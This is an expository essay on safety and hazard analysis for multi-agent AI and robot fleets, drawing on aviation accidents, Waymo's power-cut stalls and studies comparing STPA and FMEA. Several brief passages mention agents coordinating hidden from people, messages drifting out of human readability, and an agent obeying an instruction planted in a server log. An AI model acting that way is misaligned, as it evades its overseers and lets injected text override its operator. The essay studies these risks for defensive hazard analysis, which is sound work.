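Software can repair some communication failures better than people can. It can number every message, detect a missing one within milliseconds and request a new copy without getting tired. LLM agents can also ask for clarification in ordinary language, but only if something makes them doubt the message. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, agents often accepted incomplete evidence.

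When communication fails in a system run by people, an analyst might reasonably assume that someone will ask again or pick up a telephone. With AI agents, the analyst can count this kind of repair as a safeguard only if the design states what triggers it, which other channel the agent can use, and what that channel shares with the one that failed.

### How fast do errors and lessons spread?

An error in a shared file can reach a fleet before anyone reads the first alarm. At Tenerife, about 30 seconds passed between the copilot's ambiguous phrase and the collision. In that time, a faulty camera service that sends ten positions a second to each of twelve robots would send about 3,600 wrong positions.

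Human organisations are slower than multi-agent AI systems, but not always slow enough for someone to step in. The Überlingen aircraft collided 43 seconds after the controller's first instruction. Errors in written rules can also spread widely among people. The contradictory guidance on TCAS had reached national authorities and airlines long before the collision.

The analyst can compare how long an error takes to reach a dangerous number of agents with how long it takes to detect and stop the error. If a faulty map reaches all 12 robots in 2 seconds and the supervisor needs 20 seconds to halt them, the supervisor can limit the damage but can't keep the error from spreading.

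Lessons spread unevenly among people. Three months after Überlingen, BFU recommended requiring pilots to follow TCAS even if a controller tells them otherwise. In June 2011, two aircraft came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of each other near Bern. One crew had followed TCAS at first, but then followed the controller. This account comes from a weak source, a forum post by Squawk7777 (2013) that copies a news summary of the Swiss investigation, but it suggests that nine years after Überlingen, not every crew followed the rule automatically.

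An operator can send a new rule to a whole fleet overnight, and every robot will retain it. This is an advantage if the rule is right, but Waymo needed more than two updates to stop its parked cars from honking. Another manufacturer's robots in the same building won't receive the update. After an incident, the analyst should check which version each robot runs, then repeat every part of the analysis that the new rule affects.

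### Who notices that something is odd?

The THERP handbook calculates the probability that a technician will miscalibrate three devices using the same test equipment. There is a 1% chance that the technician sets up the equipment wrongly. If so, the first device seems to need adjusting, and the technician adjusts it. When the second device seems wrong too, the technician becomes suspicious nine times out of ten and finds the mistake. Otherwise, the technician adjusts the second and third devices as well. The probability of getting all three wrong is 0.01 × 1 × 0.1 × 1, or 0.001.

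An agent told only to adjust any device that is out of range would adjust all three, so the probability would be 0.01, ten times as high. A simple rule could prevent this, such as rechecking the test equipment whenever two devices in a row need adjusting. Unlike the technician, the agent would follow the rule every time, but it would waste time when both devices really had drifted. The rule also would not catch other oddities, such as a device that is suddenly too hot to touch.

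When an agent replaces a human operator, an analyst can no longer count "the operator notices" as a safeguard. The analyst has to replace that entry with a specific check and state the conditions under which it works and the action that follows.

That entry was often too optimistic for people as well. At Überlingen, an audible collision warning sounded 32 seconds before the impact, and nobody in the control room noticed it. Even when crew members did notice a vital discrepancy, as the KLM flight engineer and the Tupolev's copilot did, they couldn't get their captains to act on it. If a warehouse robot detects that its position disagrees with a floor marker, someone must decide whether it may stop only itself or also its neighbours. Letting it stop its neighbours will prevent some accidents but cause more needless stops.

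### When people and agents use the same signals

Most of the agents in this comparison would work among people. Reid and colleagues focus on how agents affect each other, but they acknowledge that the people who supervise or work with the agents can change the risks.

Überlingen already involved both people and automated systems. The two TCAS computers gave their crews compatible instructions, but no system sent these to the controller automatically, so he depended on a radio call, which he missed. The BFU recommended developing an automatic link to send such instructions to controllers. Warehouse workers have the same problem if robots agree by radio which will cross first, because the workers can see only which robot slows down.

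People can also compensate for agents' behaviour, which makes a small trial look safer than full use. San Francisco drivers swerved around stopped robotaxis while they had room to do so. In a single lane they couldn't. Suppose cars reach a dark traffic light in one lane and each takes four seconds to go, so 900 get through in an hour. An automated car waits an extra 30 seconds for confirmation:

| Share of cars that wait | Average time per car | Cars per hour |
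|---|---|---|
| None | 4 seconds | 900 |
| 1% | 4.3 seconds | 837 |
| 10% | 7 seconds | 514 |
| 50% | 19 seconds | 189 |

A trial with 1% automated cars would show a loss of 7%, which ordinary variation in traffic could easily hide. The analyst should repeat the calculation for the number of agents the operator expects to have in a few years. For every signal, the analysis should also state how people and agents will each interpret it, and who doesn't receive it.

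### One person, many agents

Remote supervision restores some human judgement, but it also creates a shared channel. A remote Waymo worker advises the car on the safest action instead of driving it, and the car typically then proceeds, according to Axios. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in San Francisco when a power cut overloaded its help desk.

Smith also speculated at the time that the advice might have reached the cars but their software accepted none of it. This would be worth testing, because adding staff would not fix that problem. Axios reported that the power cut had knocked out mobile networks, and experts it consulted suspected a lost connection. An analyst therefore has at least three failure modes to examine: nobody answers, the answer doesn't reach the car, or the car's software rejects it.

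Smith also questions whether a car that stops in a traffic lane to wait for help should count as fully responsible for its own driving. He argues that it might belong at level 3 in the standard classification of automated vehicles, which relies on a person to take over, and not at level 4, which doesn't. For a hazard analysis, the car's dependence on help matters more than its level. If the car needs an answer from the help desk to get out of an intersection, the help desk is part of its driving system.

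The number of agents a person supervises is a poor guide to their workload. The controller at Überlingen was handling only three aircraft, but two needed him just as the third called on another frequency. BFU recommended having at least two controllers on duty at all times, plus another for approaches to the smaller airports. Stensrud and colleagues studied a Norwegian drone course in which operators with no more than three drones sometimes missed important cues among the alerts.

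Similar requests can also reduce a supervisor's attention. If twelve robots ask whether an aisle is clear and a worker has wrongly approved the first four, the fifth approval is hardly an independent check. The technician in the THERP example accepted the third adjustment after failing to question the second. A supervisor should therefore count as one safeguard for the whole group of requests, up to a stated number at once, and only if the event that causes the requests does not also cut the supervisor's link. Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety specialist, suggested to Axios that Waymo hold mock disaster drills with city officials. Such drills would test the supervisors and the link together.

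### Are automated fleets easier to analyse?

When people run a system, investigators cannot always establish why they acted as they did. BFU had flight recorders, radio recordings and radar data from Überlingen, but it could not establish why the Tupolev's pilot briefly pulled back on the control column six seconds after he received a TCAS instruction to climb. He might have been reacting to the instruction or to his copilot's remark, but BFU thought he was adjusting the rate of descent. At Tenerife, the investigators could only suggest reasons for the captain's decision to take off, such as strict new limits on duty time and worsening weather.

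With a robot, an analyst can often load the recorded inputs into the same software, run the decision again, and then change one input at a time. No one can do this with a pilot who has died. If all twelve robots run the same version, they all share any fault found in one, and one correction will fix them all. But the replay requires a log of everything the software received, and outsiders may not be able to get that log. San Francisco, for example, still lacks the detailed data on Waymo's stops.

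An analyst learns less from a thousand hours with twelve identical robots than from a thousand hours with twelve different drivers, because the robots may all have the same undiscovered weakness. LLM agents are harder to analyse than simpler robots because they may answer the same request differently the next time.

People also change slowly enough that analysts still use a handbook from the early 1980s, despite the weaknesses in its numbers. By contrast, an error rate measured on one version of an AI agent may be out of date after the next update.

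## How far can such an analysis be trusted?

A finished hazard analysis doesn't show which hazards it missed. Measuring how much a method misses would require a complete list of the system's hazards, which nobody has. Researchers therefore compare methods. This shows the hazards that one analyst found and another missed, but not directly those that both missed.

### Two analysts and one braking system

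In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) examined a car system that warns of a collision ahead and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. One researcher had already analysed it with STPA. A second, with 20 years of industry experience, then analysed it with FMEA, working from the same documents without looking at the earlier results. The researchers roughly estimated that the two analyses took about the same time.

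According to the paper, both methods found 13 of the hazards, STPA alone found 9 and FMEA alone found 8, but its table of matches gives 11, 11 and 8. The mismatch seems to arise because two STPA hazards each correspond to two FMEA entries, so 13 FMEA entries match only 11 STPA hazards. The percentages elsewhere in the paper also fit 11, 11 and 8.

By that count, there were 30 hazards. STPA found 22 of them and FMEA found 19. STPA missed the manual brake failing to take over, which had tied for the highest risk priority number in the FMEA. It also missed an attacker imitating a sensor. FMEA missed needless automatic braking after a false signal. Neither analyst recorded a human error, which the paper suggests may be because the system involves little human input. But if a driver brakes during automatic braking, the system switches off for that situation, so a driver then releasing the brake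 too early might have deserved an entry.

The overlap gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both analyses missed, using capture-recapture, a method biologists use to estimate fish populations. STPA found 11 of the 19 hazards on the FMEA list, or 58%. If it also found 58% of all hazards, its 22 hazards imply a total of 38, so about eight are on neither list. This assumes that the hazards one analyst found were no easier than average for the other to find. Some hazards are probably easy for everyone to find, which would make 38 too low. If the researchers overlooked a match between two differently worded entries, 38 is too high.

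Because only one person used each method, the study also can't show whether differences in the findings came from the methods or the people. The FMEA analyst might have found the false braking signal with STPA, or missed it with both.

### Twenty-one students and three methods

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) reduced that problem by rotating the methods among three groups of seven students. Each group used fault tree analysis, FMEA and STPA once, each time on a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes or the aircraft collision warning system TCAS. The students had two hours of training in each method and two hours for each analysis. The researchers then counted the software safety requirements in each group's final report.

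| Method | Average share of all requirements reported | Share of the types of requirement | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA took the longest but still produced the largest share of the combined list per hour, about 23%, compared with 21% for FMEA and 16% for fault trees. Its average time was close to the two-hour limit, so some groups may have had to stop early.

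Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first column "recall", which usually means the share of all correct answers that a method found. Here it means each method's share of the requirements that the three methods produced together, and the three averages add up to 100%. That happens if no two methods found the same requirement, or if the researchers counted shared requirements once for each method. The column could look the same even if all three methods had missed half of the important requirements.

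There were only three reports for each method, all by students with little experience of safety analysis. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner have also developed software for STPA. Sulaman and colleagues point out that people involved in developing STPA made earlier comparisons that favoured it. One of these found 19 safety requirements for an air traffic procedure that were missing from the official analysis. The developers' involvement doesn't make those requirements wrong, but we can't tell from their number whether STPA missed others.

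HAZOP has less evidence of this kind. *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* (Sun, Li and Zio, 2022) applied all four methods, including FRAM (the functional resonance analysis method), to automatic emergency braking and evaluated them with a model of how readily people accept a technology. This helps a firm decide which method its engineers would use, but it does not show which method finds the most hazards. Guiochet's comparison of HAZOP-UML with a workshop did count hazards, but for only one robot.

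For an operator, the most useful result is probably that the two lists for the braking system differed so much. Two people could analyse the warehouse separately, using different methods, and compare their lists only after both have finished. The overlap would give a rough idea of how much both have missed. The operator could also plant a fault in the design documents, such as a stop sensor that uses the shared position feed, and check whether the analysts find it.

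### Does a fleet need its own method?

Some engineers call a group of separately run machines that work together a "system of systems" and argue that it needs special methods. Others reply that every safety analysis should consider people and organisations, so separate methods have no advantage. Rae and Alexander (2011), in *Is the "System of Systems" a Useful Concept for Hazard Analysis?*, identify circumstances in which existing methods are unreliable at finding certain kinds of hazard, but these make up only some of the cases that people call systems of systems. They think using new techniques everywhere, without knowing where they work best, would be counterproductive. They recommend investing cautiously and measuring the cost and effectiveness of each new technique.

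By this reasoning, the number of robots in the warehouse matters less than how they are run. Ordinary worksheets with an extra column for the whole fleet may be enough for twelve identical robots under one operator, but a new method is easier to justify when the robots come from two manufacturers that update their software on different days.

The measurements that Rae and Alexander called for are still often missing. *Hazard Analysis on a System of Systems using the Hazard Ontology*, by Adach, Ali and colleagues, describes hazards at an automated quarry with a fixed vocabulary of eleven concepts. In one scenario, a wheel loader that failed to update sends outdated data to the other machines, and a dump truck hits it. In another, a dump truck loses its Wi-Fi connection and an excavator collides with it. Adach and colleagues call the technique promising but don't compare it with any other.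 SHARD's guide words "late" and "omission" would probably have suggested both scenarios.

The quarry study also shows why hazard counts from different studies are hard to compare. Rae and Alexander note that the word "hazard" has no agreed definition. Adach and colleagues classify the truck's collision with the loader as the hazard and the damage as the mishap. Leveson and Thomas would place the hazard earlier, when the truck gets too close to the loader.

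### What is harder about AI agents?

All these methods require a description of how each part behaves, and that description has to stay accurate. An LLM agent may behave differently after its provider updates the model, even if the operator has changed nothing. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* warns that hosted models can change without notice.

Messages in ordinary language are a second difficulty because they have no fixed set of deviations for guide words to cover. The operator can make such a channel easier to analyse by allowing only fixed fields, such as an action, a server and a condition. Guide words then work again, but the agents can no longer explain anything unusual. Reid and colleagues found that some companies pass the whole original request from one agent to the next, sometimes with a structured form, which leaves little room for misunderstanding.

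Agents can also create channels that no diagram shows. An agent that starts helper agents adds new controllers to the control structure while the system is running. Reid and colleagues also list hidden coordination between agents, and messages that drift into a form people can no longer read, among the problems of multi-agent systems.

An analyst can derive the possible channels from the agents' permissions, not just from the intended design. If ten maintenance agents can all read and edit one internal wiki, there are 90 one-way paths between them (10 × 9), even if nobody meant them to communicate there. If all ten can still read it but only two can edit it, there are 18 (2 × 9). The list becomes incomplete as soon as an agent gains access it was not supposed to have.

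### When does an analysis need repeating?

Repeating everything after every model update is rarely practical. The braking study that Pumfrey described took about 300 hours for nine flows of information. If a provider updated its model every six weeks, that would come to 2,600 hours a year, more than one person's full-time work. The operator therefore has to decide in advance which changes affect which parts of the analysis:

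| Change | What may no longer be true | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| An agent's model or instructions change | How it interprets messages, and how often it fails together with other agents | Tests with stored messages, and every entry that relies on the agent noticing something |
| A component starts using a shared channel | That the safeguards are independent | The fault tree and the search for shared causes |
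| An agent gets a new tool or permission | That the list of channels is complete | The control structure, and the guide words for the new channel |
| The fleet grows | That the help desk and the parking bays can cope | The capacity calculations |
| Another firm's agents join | That everyone follows the same rules | The control structure, and the list of who can change what |
| An accident or near miss occurs | Whatever assumption it contradicts | Every entry that uses that assumption, for all agents |

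Small changes to a system can greatly affect its calculated risk. When the warehouse engineer made the stop sensor ignore shelves, the calculated probability of a collision rose about 91-fold, yet the change might have appeared in a change log as a fix for needless stops.

The table doesn't help with changes the operator never hears about. The operator can detect some of these by sending each agent the same hundred stored messages every day, some of them outdated or incomplete, and comparing its responses with earlier ones. If an agent that used to reject 95 outdated readings now rejects 80, the operator should find out why before relying on it again. The test detects only changes that affect how an agent responds to those messages.

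### A language model as the analyst

Several research groups have used language models for parts of STPA. *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, from July 2026, presents a tool that does this and argues that the tool is a safety-relevant system. The tool might, for example, cite a standard that doesn't exist or fail to record which model wrote which part of the analysis.

In this tool, the model drafts the losses, hazards and control structure. A conventional program then creates a blank entry for every command and each of STPA's four types of unsafe control action. The model has to fill in each entry or explain why it doesn't apply. The six commands in the warehouse's control structure would produce 24 entries. But the program creates entries only for commands in the draft, so if the draft leaves out the reservation service, there will be no entries for unsafe grants.

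The tool has several other safeguards:

- Eight automatic checks look for faults such as vague wording, unverified standards and a missing statement of limitations.
- If errors remain, the tool won't produce a PDF or send an email unless the engineer gives a written reason. The engineer can always read the draft.
- A log records a digital fingerprint of every request and answer, along with the model and settings.
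- Several models can analyse the same system, and the tool reports where they disagree.

An early version of the comparison between models matched entries by their labels, so it showed total disagreement when two models had given the same controller different names. The current version compares words but still underestimates agreement. A method that compares meanings found 43 to 61 percentage points more matches.

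The researchers applied STPA to their own tool and derived eight principles for governing it, such as logging every call to a model. They added 21 principles for good analysis, then had models analyse a description of the tool and searched the results for keywords that matched the principles. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together matched all eight governance principles and 18 of the other 21. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini matched three of the governance principles and twelve of the others. The paper concludes that the model's capability is the limiting factor.

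That conclusion is weaker than it sounds. The models' instructions already contained all 29 principles, so the models did not have to discover them. They weren't simply copying the list, because the same instructions produced almost no governance matches when the system was a car's emergency brake. But the paper acknowledges that its keyword score partly measures the amount of text. When the researchers lengthened the tool's description from 227 to 490 words without adding any components, governance matches rose from three to eight.

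The 21 principles for good analysis had a clearer effect on behaviour. The researchers wrote 20 requests designed to provoke bad practice, such as inventing a citation or obeying an instruction hidden in the system description. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average safety score was 1.03 without any principles, 1.05 with a general list about being helpful, harmless and honest, and 1.85 with the 21 principles. The tool follows good practice more often with the 21 principles, but a careful, well-documented analysis can still miss a hazard.

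Models also differed greatly in how many unsafe control actions they listed. Across three conventional systems, GPT-4o averaged 45 per system and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 183. Nobody knows how many of the additional entries describe real dangers, because no safety engineers have scored the same analyses. The paper describes the tool as an aid to expert review, not a replacement for it.

### When analyst and agent share a blind spot

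Using a language model to analyse LLM agents creates a shared cause of failure. Suppose a maintenance agent treats an instruction in a server log as if it came from the operator. A similar model doing the hazard analysis may also consider this normal and mark the hazard "not applicable".

Adding a second model helps only if its errors differ from the first one's. Each pair of models in the self-analysis came from a single company, but Hossain and colleagues found that models from different companies can share errors too. Their study used models as judges to choose between responses, so errors in hazard analysis could be more or less correlated than the ones they measured.

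People who have seen a model's long, orderly list of hazards may check only what is on it, so writing their own list first can reduce the problem. An operator could also test the model on a past incident, for example by describing the San Francisco robotaxis as they were before the power cut and seeing whether the model predicts the overloaded help desk. But a model trained on news reports of that evening might reproduce the answer from them, so unpublished incidents and planted faults make better tests.

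### Who can act on the findings?

A correct finding is of little use if nobody can change the thing that causes the hazard. In their framework of August 2026, Reid and colleagues sort multi-agent systems into three tiers according to the least governance that any two interacting agents have in common. They wrote it for LLM agents and don't claim that it applies to other kinds, but the warehouse illustrates it well:

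| Tier | Who governs the agents | Basis for trust | Changing an unsafe crossing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | One organisation governs all of them | It knows where every agent comes from | The operator changes the rule for all twelve robots |
| Federated | Several organisations govern their own agents under agreed rules | The shared framework or a mediator | The operator and a contractor with its own robots have to agree |
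| Open | No central authority | Verification, or none | Delivery robots from many firms meet on a pavement, and each firm can change only its own |

Because the tier depends on the minimum, one contractor's robot is enough to make the whole warehouse federated. The operator can still run its own robots as before, but it can no longer assume that an order will reach every robot in the warehouse or that it can inspect all their logs. The contractor may also have different incentives, for example if it is paid per delivery and loses money whenever its robot waits.

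Reid and colleagues recommend starting from distrust in an open environment, and containing and verifying every interaction. Participants can improve on this by voluntarily adopting common standards and building public infrastructure, such as registries of agents' identities. No operator can do that alone, so an analyst should write down who could carry out each recommendation. If nobody could, the operator can limit its own agents' exposure or decide not to deploy them in that environment.

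Participants in an international AI safety meeting in Singapore in May 2026 agreed on how to assign some of these responsibilities. One of their ten principles for managing the risks of agents is multi-agent stability, meaning resistance to failures that arise when agents interact, such as feedback loops and cascades. Under this principle, developers should set rules for how agents delegate work and examine how errors could spread, including through shared components. Organisations that deploy agents should test them together, even if each has already passed alone. The parties share responsibility for tests across deployments that use the same models, tools or infrastructure.

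The last point comes closest to an analysis of shared channels but is also the hardest to carry out. Two competitors that use the same model service would have to test their agents together, which commercial secrecy can hinder. The principle is among the newest of the ten and is not binding.

### Standards for a machine and standards for a fleet

Many safety standards apply to a type of product. The tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* uses a list of standards for road vehicles, aircraft, medical devices, railways, machinery and several other fields, but the list has no separate category for fleets. ISO 26262 deals with electrical and electronic systems in a road vehicle, and its dependent failure analysis covers shared causes of failure within those systems. VDA 5050 covers communication across a fleet but is not a safety standard.

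The list also includes standards that aren't tied to one kind of machine, such as IEC 61508 and the American military standard MIL-STD-882E. An operator might be able to define the whole fleet as the system under one of these. You can't tell from a standard's title or category whether an edition in force in late 2026 requires an analysis of shared channels, so the operator should check its scope and detailed requirements before presenting a certificate for each robot as evidence about all twelve together.

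Suppose a rule allows each robot one unplanned stop in 1,000 hours. If twelve robots each stop that often but independently, one of them stops every 83 hours on average, and they practically never all stop at once. The fleet also meets the limit if its robots stop only when their shared camera service fails, once in 1,000 hours. But then all twelve stop together, about every six weeks if they work day and night.
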